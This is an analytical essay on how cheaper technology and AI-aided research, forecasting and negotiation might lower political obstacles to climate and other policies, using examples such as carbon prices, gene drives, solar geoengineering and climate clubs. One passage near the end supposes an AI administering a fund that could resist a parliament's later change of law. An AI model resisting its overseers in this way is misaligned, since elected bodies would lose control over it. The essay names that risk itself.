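Opponents of a policy often object to its cost, so a cheaper technology can meet their objection without changing their other views. Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. He accepts that social factors also hold back action on climate change, but he thinks AI-aided research could make that action so much cheaper and less disruptive that many of the objections would no longer apply. Other technologies avoid a political fight because they need fewer people to cooperate, or because a company can build them somewhere that allows them.

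### The carbon price a policy must impose

A carbon price is a charge for each tonne of CO2 that a company emits. It makes a clean option competitive once it covers the extra cost of that option:

carbon price needed = (cost of clean option − cost of dirty option) / emissions avoided

Suppose a tonne of steel made with coal costs 600 and releases two tonnes of CO2, while a tonne made with clean hydrogen costs 800 and releases none. Avoiding two tonnes of CO2 costs an extra 200, so clean steel needs a carbon price of 100 per tonne to compete. The government has to pass that carbon price and then defend it against steelworkers, carmakers and voters. If research lowers the cost of clean steel to 700, a carbon price of 50 is enough. If the cost falls to 600, a company planning a new steelworks will consider a clean one without any policy.

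The owner of an existing coal furnace has already paid for it, so only its running costs matter. If those are 450 per tonne of steel, the owner will keep using it even when new clean plants cost no more than new coal plants.

| Full cost of clean steel | Carbon price needed to win a new plant | Carbon price needed to replace a working coal furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 175 |
| 700 | 50 | 125 |
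| 600 | 0 | 75 |
| 450 | 0 | 0 |

Cheap clean technology could therefore end the argument over building new polluting plants long before existing ones closed. Coal also gets cheaper as customers leave, and mining companies can use AI to cut their costs.

A low enough price for clean energy would still change international negotiations, in which each country tries to leave as much of the burden as possible to the others. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* sets out the case for concentrating on technology rather than negotiation and regulation. If clean energy cost less than fossil fuel, every country would want it and there would be no burden to share. Within each country, regulation creates losers, while new technology creates industries with a reason to defend it. Mine owners would lose from cheap clean power just as they would from a carbon tax, but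 they could no longer tell voters that clean power would raise their bills. Kingsmill Bond, a strategist at the energy research group Ember, went further in *Clean electrification is inevitable*. He told Roberts (2025) that he thinks electric technology will win because it is cheaper and more efficient, whether or not politicians care about the climate.

AI can lower costs through better operation as well as through inventions. *Green and intelligent* (2025) estimates its potential in power, food and transport, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions. Climate Solutions News reports that AI could save up to 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year in the power sector, partly by raising the load factor of solar and wind farms (the share of their maximum output that they deliver) by up to 20%. A solar farm that sold 20% more electricity from the same panels could charge about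 a sixth less and earn the same income. However, the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics reports that researchers in this field have concluded that market forces alone may not be enough. They want an "active state" that directs investment and promotes cooperation between countries.

Carbon removal is the clearest case in which research can't bring the necessary carbon price to zero. Leaving a tonne of CO2 in the air costs nothing, so the carbon price has to cover the whole cost of removing it. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C would require around 4.3 billion tonnes of removal a year, which would cost $430 billion a year at $100 a tonne, or $86 billion at $20. Voters might accept the smaller bill much more readily, but someone would still have to make them pay it.

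### Fewer people who have to cooperate

Weinberg hoped that technological fixes would reduce the number of decisions people have to make. A vaccine that needs fewer doses is a simple example. Suppose 80% of families attend any given vaccination appointment, and missing one appointment does not make them more likely to miss another. A two-dose vaccine will fully protect 64% of children, while a vaccine that works after one dose will protect 80% without families becoming any more willing to attend.

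A better vaccine doesn't remove the need for wide cooperation, however. To stop an infection from spreading, the share of people who are immune must reach:

share needed = 1 − 1/R

R is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If R is 5, 80% of people must be immune to stop the spread, which the single-dose vaccine would just reach. For measles, with an R of about 15, the share is 93%. The vaccine's designers could make appointments easier to keep, but they would still depend on almost every parent to have their children vaccinated.

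Gene drives would need far fewer people to take part. Normally, a parent passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. With a perfect drive, the share of gene copies without it is squared in every generation. If 99% of copies lack the drive at first, 28% lack it after seven generations and 0.6% after nine. This assumes the mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm. A drive meant to reduce their numbers would spread more slowly, and resistant mosquitoes might appear.

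Releasing mosquitoes that carry a gene drive would not depend on families hanging up a bed net every night. But families couldn't opt out, and mosquitoes cross borders. The release also needs permission from a government, which can withdraw it. In August 2025, Burkina Faso stopped a malaria project that had released genetically modified mosquitoes, even though these did not yet carry a gene drive.

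Products that people can buy for themselves avoid this kind of veto. Amodei observes that opposition to new technology is often more vocal than effective, and that most people eventually adopt it when they can choose for themselves. He thinks the technologies that politics has actually held back, such as nuclear power, are ones that require a collective decision. This suggests that, other things being equal, an AI looking for ways to cut emissions should favour a better home battery over a reactor design.

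The distinction is useful, but politicians can turn an individual choice into a collective one. Lab-grown meat should be ideal for this route, since shoppers can try it without anyone's permission. Italy banned its sale in 2023, and Florida in 2024. Livestock farmers asked legislators for protection before the product was popular.

### Places that permit what others forbid

A project that needs ten approvals fails if one official refuses, but a company that can build in any of 50 places needs only one to accept. If each place has a 5% chance of accepting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is:

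1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Governments copy each other and respond to the same pressures, so the real chance would be lower. Even so, the calculation shows why a prediction that politics will stop a technology everywhere needs more support than one that it will stop a single project. A commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, LessWrong's discussion of the essay, makes a similar point about all the bottlenecks that Amodei expects to limit even much smarter AI. The commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed them up or get around them.

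This route works best for things that people can move. A chemical company can choose which country to build its factory in, and a drug company can choose where to run its clinical trials. But a new tower in Dubai doesn't help a family that needs a flat in London, and a power line has to cross the land between its two ends. Even when production can move, the importing country can refuse to admit the product or charge for it at the border, as the European Union does with its carbon levy on imported steel and cement.

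Europe introduced that levy because polluters can also benefit from moving abroad. A steelmaker that faces a carbon price in one country may move to another that has none. Companies' ability to choose where they operate therefore weakens climate policy as well as the obstacles to clean technology, and a more capable AI would be good at finding ways around both.

### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

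With solar geoengineering, the political problem becomes too much action rather than too little. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect about 1% of sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the Earth by about 0.5°C over the following year or two. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost $8 billion a year. At that price, any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it.

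Countries free ride on emission cuts, because each one benefits when others pay for them. Weitzman calls the opposite problem the "free driver". If cooling the planet costs almost nothing and other countries can't easily reverse it, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone.

His model gives each country a preferred level of cooling and counts its loss in proportion to how far the actual level is from that. Every unit of excess costs λ, and every unit of shortfall costs 1 − λ. He somewhat arbitrarily suggests three quarters for λ, so that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. Take five countries of equal population that want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C of cooling:

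| Who decides | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may cool the Earth | 0°C | 0.675 |
| Three quarters of votes needed for any increase | 0.2°C | 0.625 |
| Simple majority | 0.4°C | 0.775 |
| Any country may act alone | 1.5°C | 3.6 |

In this example, letting any country act alone is more than five times as bad as a complete ban. Weitzman proves that, in his model, the level with the lowest total loss always wins if an increase needs a share λ of the votes and a decrease needs 1 − λ. Here, an increase needs 75% of the votes and a decrease needs 25%. Four of the five countries would vote to go from zero to 0.2°C, which is enough, but only three would vote to go on to 0.4°C. One country would prefer to return to zero, but it has only 20% of the votes.

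Weitzman thinks such a rule might be easier to agree on than emission cuts, because countries would not have to divide up a large bill. He calls his proposal naive, since there are few precedents for binding international votes. The result depends on every country having the same λ and on losses rising steadily with distance. A country that expected to lose its monsoon would probably reject both assumptions, and the country that wanted 1.5°C might ignore the vote.

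AI could help design safer particles and predict how they would affect rainfall in each region. But the cost is already low enough for one country to act alone, so lowering it further would mainly increase the number of possible free drivers. Better forecasts could even worsen the dispute if they showed which countries would lose.

The particles would also leave the CO2 in the air, so the oceans would continue to acidify. According to figures Weitzman cites, about 70% of the extra CO2 would remain a century after all emissions stopped. People would have to keep spraying for generations unless they removed the CO2. If the spraying stopped, the cooling would disappear within a few years. The prospect of spraying might do harm even today, because a steelmaker who expects it to make governments relax carbon prices has less reason to build a clean plant.

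Private companies have already entered the field. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released sulphur dioxide from balloons since 2022 and sells "cooling credits", though its quantities are far too small to affect the climate. After it launched balloons in Mexico, the government there announced a ban in January 2023. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own particles, raised $60 million in October 2025 and hopes to sell its system to governments. Tennessee and Florida have outlawed such releases. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2010 to discourage geoengineering, with an exception for small studies, but their decision isn't binding and the United States isn't a party.

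### Industry that needs few people

Inventions still have to be built, and the people who build and run factories can strike, quit or vote. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if AI reduced the need for these workers, and they divide the process into stages.

At first, AI directs human workers. It might watch them through phones or cameras and give each one moment-to-moment advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that more productive workers could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and former office workers who take manual jobs could double it again. They round the combined effect to a tenfold increase. They note that directing workers this way might reduce freedom. Workers who disliked constant monitoring could well ask their unions or governments to forbid it.

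In the next stage, robots do the physical work, including the construction of more robots. Two rough methods suggest how fast they could multiply:

1. American manufacturers own buildings and machines worth about twice the value they add in a year. If they put all of that value into new capacity, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one.
2. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked around the clock as well as a productive person, its work would be worth about $240,000 a year, and it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories as well lengthens this to about a year.

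Later, very small machines might double within days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base that limit on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, which shows at most that such fast doubling is physically possible. The doubling time in the earlier stage also matters. An industry that doubles every year grows to about 1,000 times its original size in ten years, compared with 32 times if it doubles every two years.

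*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure with more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates the fastest that all these industries together could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. This requires AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, the economy would still double every 20 months.

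The change would start much more slowly, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for this purpose. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* identifies energy as the slowest to expand of the sectors critical for growth. A country that refused to burn more fossil fuel could still grow, but its output would double closer to every two years. In the short run, ordinary people might pay more for physical goods, as investors outbid them for steel and builders.

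Cunningham (2026) points out that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. But history suggests people can loosen such limits. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, land rents in Europe stayed nearly flat after 1750 even though population, wages and capital grew quickly, probably because coal replaced wood and other products of the land. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in ore prices would hardly slow the economy.

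A large robot industry could still need a lot of land. In the upper limit that Davidson and Hadshar's paper considers, robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, enough to power 100 trillion of them, or about 12,000 per person. Solar panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the planet to supply this, an area nearly as large as all its land. Conflicts over land would begin long before that. An industry without workers would avoid labour disputes, but it would still need permission to build power plants and could face opposition from people living nearby.

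Binder expects that "someone would say yes" to the robots. If one American state banned them, another would collect the profits, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. Even if those two countries agreed to a ban, they would still have to monitor every other country. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers why authoritarian governments might have an advantage. Such a country could fail to build advanced AI first and still become the dominant industrial power. If so, the ability to choose a jurisdiction would favor the governments that listen least to objections.

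A commenter on Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables cover what factories need from each other but not what governments will allow. Even if robots made very cheap solar panels and homes, buyers would still need permission to put them up.

### Three rules for technological fixes

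Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published a test for such proposals in *Nature* in December 2008, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes as a way to decide where to invest. In plain words, their rules are:

1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that leads from the problem to the solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial standards.
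3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

*Three rules for technological fixes* mainly compares vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Researchers have studied both extensively, but their work has improved vaccination much more. A vaccine does much the same thing in every clinic, but how well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home. Teachers also disagree about which method is best.

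| Route | Does the technology itself do the job? | Can people agree on whether it worked? | Is there a core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap clean steel | Yes, wherever a plant uses it | Yes, from costs and emissions | Yes, though few plants exist |
| Single-dose vaccine | Yes, for those who accept it | Yes, from infections | Yes, in existing vaccines |
| Gene drive | Yes, if it spreads as planned | On malaria cases, but less on harm to nature | Only in the laboratory |
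| Solar geoengineering | It cools the Earth but leaves the CO2 | On temperature, but not on who caused a drought | No system at full scale |
| Automated industry | It makes goods but doesn't share them out | On output, but not on whether life is better | Yes for factories, not for ones that copy themselves |

Clean steel does better on this test than solar geoengineering, although geoengineering would cost far less and need far fewer people. Advanced AI could help most with the third rule, by creating a technical core where none exists. It could also help with the second when people disagree about facts, such as whether spraying made a drought more likely, but it couldn't settle how much drought in one country is acceptable in exchange for less heat in another. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choice and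 policy-making. A good score is therefore a reason to fund research, but it doesn't entitle anyone to use the result.

### Safeguards and the will of voters

Some political obstacles are safeguards, such as drug trials, and others express what voters want. Going around them assumes that they shouldn't be there. A town may understand what a robot factory would bring and still prefer to keep its fields. North (2025), a critic of Amodei's essay, asks who would empower a group of very clever people to act, and expects them to misjudge how strongly others would contest their plans. He describes politics as a way for many conflicting aspirations to coexist without violence or consensus. If a technology settles a matter first, people who disagree lose the chance to pursue their aspirations through politics.

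This objection is much weaker against some routes than others. A company that sells clean power for less than coal power does not override anyone's vote, and the coal company has no right to its customers. A landowner who blocks a power line that most voters want can't claim to speak for those voters. It matters more whether the people affected can still refuse. Buyers can refuse clean steel and parents can refuse a vaccine, but a village can't refuse a gene drive that arrives from across the border, and nobody can avoid the effects of a sunshade. Those technologies require a fair decision before the first release, so these technologies make political agreement more urgent.

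Amodei expects an aligned AI, one with sound values, to respect the law and other safeguards. He also worries that some people will opt out of technologies that would help them, as opponents of vaccines do, but he doesn't think it's ethical to coerce them. North replies that a person could reasonably accept AI's medical benefits and still refuse its influence on social media.

An AI that obeyed the law would not run secret drug trials or release mosquitoes without authorisation. But it could legally help a company move its robots to a state with looser rules, or help a government cool the planet using flights that the government had legalised itself. It could therefore still help one country impose its choice on other countries, unless those countries had all agreed on rules beforehand or the AI's values included some regard for people the law does not cover.

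## Which political obstacles more intelligence could remove

Suppose economists agree that a carbon tax would do more good than harm, and a parliament still rejects it. Its members may expect other countries to get most of the benefit. Voters may not know which of them would be worse off. Coal miners may doubt that the government would keep paying the compensation it offers. Or most people may understand the tax but care more about something else. Better knowledge, forecasts and negotiation would help with some of these obstacles but do almost nothing about others.

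### Free riding

*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) notes that many people consider free riding, in which countries leave others to pay for emission cuts, a key obstacle to climate policy. In a group of ten equal countries, for example, cutting emissions might cost a country 4 and give each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1.

| | It cuts emissions | It does nothing |
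|---|---|---|
| None of the others cut | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
| All nine others cut | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 |

Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to cut emissions. Each country is better off by 3 units if it doesn't cut, whatever the others do. So no country cuts and each gets 0, although each would get 6 if they all cut. All ten governments may understand this. A better climate model would not change their decision, and an AI adviser that cared only about its own country's interests would recommend against cutting.

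Invention could help only if it brought the cost below 1. Every country would then cut emissions for its own sake, without a treaty. If research only halved the cost to 2, a country acting alone would still lose 1. Real countries, however, can choose among many measures with different costs, so more measures would gradually become worthwhile as costs fell.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out how much countries would do by themselves if each could choose how strict to be. In Nordhaus (2015), *Climate Clubs*, a country that considers only its own interests sets its carbon price like this:

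its carbon price = its share of world output × the harm one tonne of CO2 does to the whole world

If each country's share of the harm is proportional to the size of its economy, each of ten countries with equal economies would set a tenth of the price that would be best for them all. With the actual sizes of countries' economies, the world average would be about 12% of that price.

Voluntary treaties improve on this only slightly. Two countries can agree to count the harm their emissions do to each other, which doubles the carbon price each of them sets. But as more countries join, the agreed price rises, and so does the amount each country could save by leaving while the rest keep cutting emissions. In a simple version of the model, only groups of two or three countries last. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and the carbon price would reach a fifth of the best level.

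Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so they could threaten to stop cutting if any country cheats. In the example, though, if one country cheated, the other nine would still get 5 each by continuing to cut, and nothing if they all stopped. The cheating country can therefore expect them to continue.

### Penalties and climate clubs

Any penalty above 3 would make cutting emissions the better choice in the example. Nordhaus proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside. He tested this in a model that divides the 2011 world economy into 15 regions. In one case, the target price is $25 per tonne, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off joining than staying out, but with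 a 4% tariff it would be $44.1 billion better off joining.

Without a tariff, no region joined in any version. A 3% tariff was enough to achieve the full gains from cooperation at a carbon price of $25, and a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join, because cutting emissions cost so much that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. With medium tariffs, countries actually charged a lower average carbon price when the club aimed for $100 than when it aimed for $50.

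Full membership would have cut emissions by 36% at $50 and by 72% at $100. Nordhaus concluded that reaching zero emissions would require better technology. AI could therefore help diplomacy, since an invention that makes clean steel cheaper also reduces the penalty needed to keep members in a strict club.

AI could also help detect cheating. If a country saves 3 by cheating and faces a penalty of 5 if caught, a 50% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 2.5, which is less than it saves. If satellites and AI raise that chance to 90%, the expected penalty rises to 4.5, which is more than it saves. Nordhaus's club needs less monitoring because a carbon tax is a public law, but members would still have to watch for tax rebates that quietly cancelled it out.

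The results depend heavily on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. In the model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member, because it could put a 2% tariff on everyone else. In practice, its trading partners would probably respond with their own tariffs. Nordhaus wants countries to amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but they would have to agree on that first. The European Union's levy on the carbon in imported steel and cement does not test his proposal. He found that such levies do little to persuade countries to join, because much of what causes emissions is not traded internationally. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

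A lack of computing power has not held back climate clubs. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 different clubs, and Nordhaus's program could already search them for stable ones in 2015. Governments launched a forum called the Climate Club in 2023, but without penalties for non-members.

Better negotiators might even make some agreements less stable. Nordhaus imagines three regions that would gain 300 from cooperating and can divide the gain by majority vote. They first agree on 100 each. Two of them can then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could respond by offering one of the two 120, and the bargaining could continue indefinitely, because some majority would always gain from a different division. AI agents would find the next offer faster without ever reaching a final one. Nordhaus avoids the problem by ruling out side payments and having countries bargain over a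 single number, the carbon price. He would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose.

### Not knowing who will gain

People sometimes vote against a reform because they can't tell how it would affect them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, tried to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey were rarely enthusiastic about freer trade before it came but often defended it strongly afterwards. Authoritarian governments had imposed the reforms against the businesses' wishes.

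Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty are sure to gain 1. Of the other sixty, 15 will gain 1 and 45 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the sixty therefore expects:

(15 × 1 − 45 × 1) / 60 = −0.5

| Voters | Vote without a forecast | Vote with an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 sure winners | For | For |
| 15 who will gain without knowing it | Against | For |
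| 45 who will lose | Against | Against |
| Result | Fails, 40 to 60 | Passes, 55 to 45 |

The sixty are not irrational or especially afraid of risk. Everyone may even know that a majority would gain, and the reform still fails.

Of the obstacles considered here, this one suits AI best because it comes from a lack of information. But AI would have to forecast how the reform would affect each individual. Economists could already say that freer trade would help more people than it hurt, but the owner of a small textile firm needed to know whether that firm would find customers abroad. Voters would also have to trust the forecast. A government that wanted the reform would need to convince only 11 of the 15 hidden winners, and it could be tempted to tell some of the 45 losers that they would gain as well.

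Accurate forecasts can also defeat a reform. Suppose that nine of the sixty uncertain voters will gain 10 each and the other 51 will lose 1 each. Each of the sixty expects to gain 0.65 on average, so the reform passes unanimously. If a forecast identifies the nine, the reform fails by 49 votes to 51, although the total gain would have been 79.

Fernandez and Rodrik describe cases of both kinds and explain why ignorance still favours the status quo over time. People learn whether they gain from a reform only if it passes. They can then repeal it if most of them lost, but if they voted it down, they have no reason to vote differently next time. Good forecasts would remove this bias, because people could learn how a reform would affect them without first living under it.

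A forecast made before a reform can miss how people's interests change afterwards. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, points out that reform encourages people to move into work that benefits from it, and that they may then vote to keep it. Suppose a weaver earns 10 each electoral term. After a trade reform, she would earn 6 a term as a weaver, or could retrain at a one-time cost of 3 and earn 11 a term. Over two terms, the reform would leave her with at most 19 instead of 20, so she votes against it if she knows this. If it passes anyway, she retrains, and at the next election she votes to keep it because she would earn 11 with it and 10 without it.

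Compensation could win over people who know they will lose. In the second example, the nine big winners could pay each of the 51 losers slightly more than 1 and still keep about 4 each. If the nine stopped paying, the losers would have the votes to repeal the reform. When 55 people gain and 45 lose, the winners can make a similar offer, but the losers would not have the votes to enforce it. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that a majority can break its promise once the reform is in place.

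### Promises that nobody can enforce

The Coase theorem, which concerns costless bargaining between a polluter and its neighbours, has a political version. If a policy makes the country as a whole better off, those who gain can pay those who lose, so nobody needs to block it, whoever is in power. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, objects that such a deal requires a promise about the future, and no outside body can force the people who control the state to keep that promise.

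Consider a region that lives from coal. Closing its mines would bring the rest of the country 10 billion and cost the region 4 billion. The government offers the region 500 million a year for ten years, or 5 billion in total. But once the mines have closed, miners can't strike and the region has no coal to withhold. A later government might prefer to spend the money elsewhere. If the programme has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the region can expect:

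0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 2.9 billion

That is less than the 4 billion the region would lose, so it keeps its mines open and the country misses out on a net gain of 6 billion. The region would accept only if the payments had about a 96% chance of surviving each year. Offering more money might not be enough, because larger payments give later governments a stronger reason to cancel them.

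An AI that forecast politics perfectly would confirm the region's doubts. Monitoring would help with hidden breaches, such as local officials diverting the money or an owner secretly reopening a mine. But it would not help when a government cancels the programme, because that happens openly in the budget.

To enforce the promise, parliament might put the 5 billion in a fund and have an AI pay it out by fixed rules. A human trustee could do the same job as long as the law protected the fund. If a later parliament changed the law to take the money back, the AI would have to obey or resist. An AI that could resist successfully would be the outside enforcer that Acemoglu says politics lacks, but it would also have power over an elected parliament. The region would have to trust whoever controlled the AI.

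A deal that needs less trust would be safer. If the region has ten similar mines, the government could pay 450 million as each one closes. The region would lose 400 million per mine, and neither side would risk more than one payment or one mine at a time. AI could help find such arrangements, check within days that a mine had closed and handle the paperwork. The government would have to find the money sooner, probably by borrowing.

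*The Political Coase Theorem*, which reports a laboratory experiment, supports this approach. Groups reached better results when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when some had more than others. In a laboratory, however, researchers make sure that commitments hold.

The commitment problem Acemoglu describes also affects bargains with rulers. Citizens might gladly pay a dictator to step down, but once he had given up the army he could not make them pay. Climate policy faces a version of this problem in which one side can't bargain at all, because people alive today pay for cuts in emissions and many of those who benefit are not yet born. Governments can partly get around this by borrowing to pay for the cuts, so that future taxpayers share the cost.

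### Are countries the right players?

Nordhaus's model treats each country as a single player pursuing its national interest, and he acknowledges that it leaves out party politics and ideology. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that it therefore misses the main conflict. They think distributive conflicts within countries, which are disputes over who gains and who loses from a policy, explain climate policy better than free riding between countries. If they are right, diplomats have worried too much about countries cheating, as BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* suggests in describing their work.

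Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if free riding were the main obstacle to climate action, governments would match each other's efforts and would do little without a treaty to stop others from cheating. Their review of climate policies supported neither prediction. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so the evidence could not count against those models.

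The example of the ten countries supports this reply. Doing nothing is the best choice there whether or not the others act, so a free rider has no reason to match anyone. Nordhaus's formula also gives every country some carbon price without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, nevertheless maintained that nobody had produced good evidence for the free-riding account. It is fair to ask for such evidence, because a theory that fits both matching and not matching needs other support.

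The formula predicts that large economies should have higher carbon prices than small ones. Sweden produces less than 1% of world output, so if each tonne emitted does $25 of harm worldwide, Sweden's own interest would justify a price of less than 25 cents. Its carbon tax has been above $100 for years. By the same formula, the United States, with about a quarter of world output, should charge around $6, but it has no national carbon price. Two countries are too few to test the formula, and governments also use policies other than carbon prices, but something other than the size of the economy must explain differences this large.

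Surveys add some evidence about voters. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little public enthusiasm for reciprocity in climate policy. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. A government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy among people in other countries only if it was unconditional, whereas a negotiator worried about free riding would normally prefer a conditional pledge. But the result also means that voters respond to other countries' promises, so international politics still matters to them.

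In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Colgan, Green and Hale describe a conflict between owners of property that causes warming, such as coal plants, and owners of property that warming threatens, such as coastal houses. They call this politics "existential" because both groups may lose some or all of what they own. They believe that obstruction by the first group has been a large barrier to climate policy, and that the conflict will intensify as losses on both sides grow. A response in E-International Relations agrees that scholars have long relied on the collective-action view, but finds that the asset-based view has limits too. Colgan, Green and Hale deliberately start from material interests and leave others to add the influence of ideas.

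Forecasts could change this kind of conflict by showing people which side they are on. A homeowner who learns that floods will probably make her house unsaleable within 20 years has a new reason to support climate policy. But she might instead sell early or demand a sea wall. The owner of a coal plant could use an equally good forecast to decide when lobbying would be most effective.

Both accounts may be partly right. Writing in The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus accepted that lobbying and the expense of cutting emissions play a part, but called free riding the fundamental reason for slow progress. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, connects the two accounts. Climate policy imposes concentrated costs on fossil fuel producers, which they pass on to consumers or avoid by lobbying against the policy, and governments then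 fail to cooperate.

In the ten-country example, domestic conflict can change the cost of 4. Suppose cutting emissions costs the economy 2, but pressure from coal owners leads the government to treat the cost as 4. Paying off the coal owners would bring the cost back to 2, but a country acting alone would still gain only 1, so it would also need a penalty or cheaper technology. Where wind turbine makers have more influence than coal owners, the government might see a cost below 1 and act alone.

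The accounts imply different uses for AI. If free riding is the main obstacle, AI should help make clean technology cheaper and international penalties easier to enforce. If owners of fossil assets are the obstacle, who gains political power matters more. In *Existential Politics*, Green argues that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero policies all cater to those owners. She would use international tax, finance and trade institutions to constrain fossil asset owners and create new owners of green assets. AI could draft such tax rules quickly, but oil companies would still oppose them in parliament.

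### Conflicts that money cannot settle

The owner of a coal plant who fears losing 100 million would probably accept 120 million to close it, but other opponents would refuse any sum. In 1993, economists asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store that the authorities were considering building there. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the economists added an offer of yearly compensation. Many residents had apparently seen the question as one of civic duty until the offer made it seem like a business deal. An AI negotiator that assumed everyone could be paid to agree would have lost their support.

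Some disagreements about values look like technical ones. Nordhaus uses a harm of $24 per tonne of CO2 in his central case, but notes that other studies range from $10 to $100, depending on their goals and discount rates. A discount rate sets how much less a future loss counts than the same loss today. Suppose a tonne of CO2 will cause $1,000 of damage in 100 years:

| Discount rate | What that damage counts for today |
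|---|---|
| 1% a year | $370 |
| 3% a year | $52 |
| 5% a year | $8 |

If AI showed that the damage in 100 years would be $1,200 instead of $1,000, its present value would rise by a fifth at any given discount rate, while the choice of rate changes that value almost fiftyfold. That choice is partly factual. If people in 100 years are much richer, a loss of $1,000 will hurt them less, and better growth forecasts would help to estimate this. But whether harm matters less simply because it happens later is a moral question, and two people with the same forecast can answer it differently.

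Arguments can change people's values, though the effects of AI persuasion on political opinions have so far mostly faded within months. AI could do more where people care about different parts of a decision. If a village mainly wants dark skies and a wind company mainly wants taller turbines, the company can pay for warning lights that switch on only when an aircraft approaches, and the village can accept the height. This kind of trade fails when both sides want opposite things on the same point, such as whether to keep a valley wild or build homes there. A vote can decide what happens to the valley, but the losing side will still think the majority chose wrongly.

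Negotiators also have trouble telling the two kinds of conflict apart, because people can gain by hiding which one they are in. A landowner who insists that no payment could replace his family's hill may mean it, or may be waiting for a higher offer. An AI could look for clues in his past behavior. It could also raise the offer to see whether he gives in, but if he expects the offer to rise, he has reason to keep refusing.

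## Whether cheap technology has overcome political resistance before

Solar power is the most hopeful precedent for the claim that better technology makes political obstacles matter less. People can put solar panels on their own roofs even when a neighbouring landowner is blocking a power line. Nuclear power is a less hopeful precedent, because it worked and still stalled in several countries. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is harder to classify, because governments agreed to it while chemists were still developing many of the substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

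### The learning curve

A technology's learning rate is the percentage by which its cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. The usual formulas are:

cost = starting cost × Q^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Q is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. With a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32 and each doubling of Q reduces the cost to 80% of its previous level. After five doublings, Q is 32 and the cost is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its original level.

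Forecasters call this relationship Wright's law. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of it that researchers had already checked against the history of 50 technologies. Most technologies do not get steadily cheaper. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better drilling and mining have only made up for deposits becoming harder to reach. Solar power, wind power and batteries are among the few technologies whose costs have fallen by roughly 10% a year for decades.

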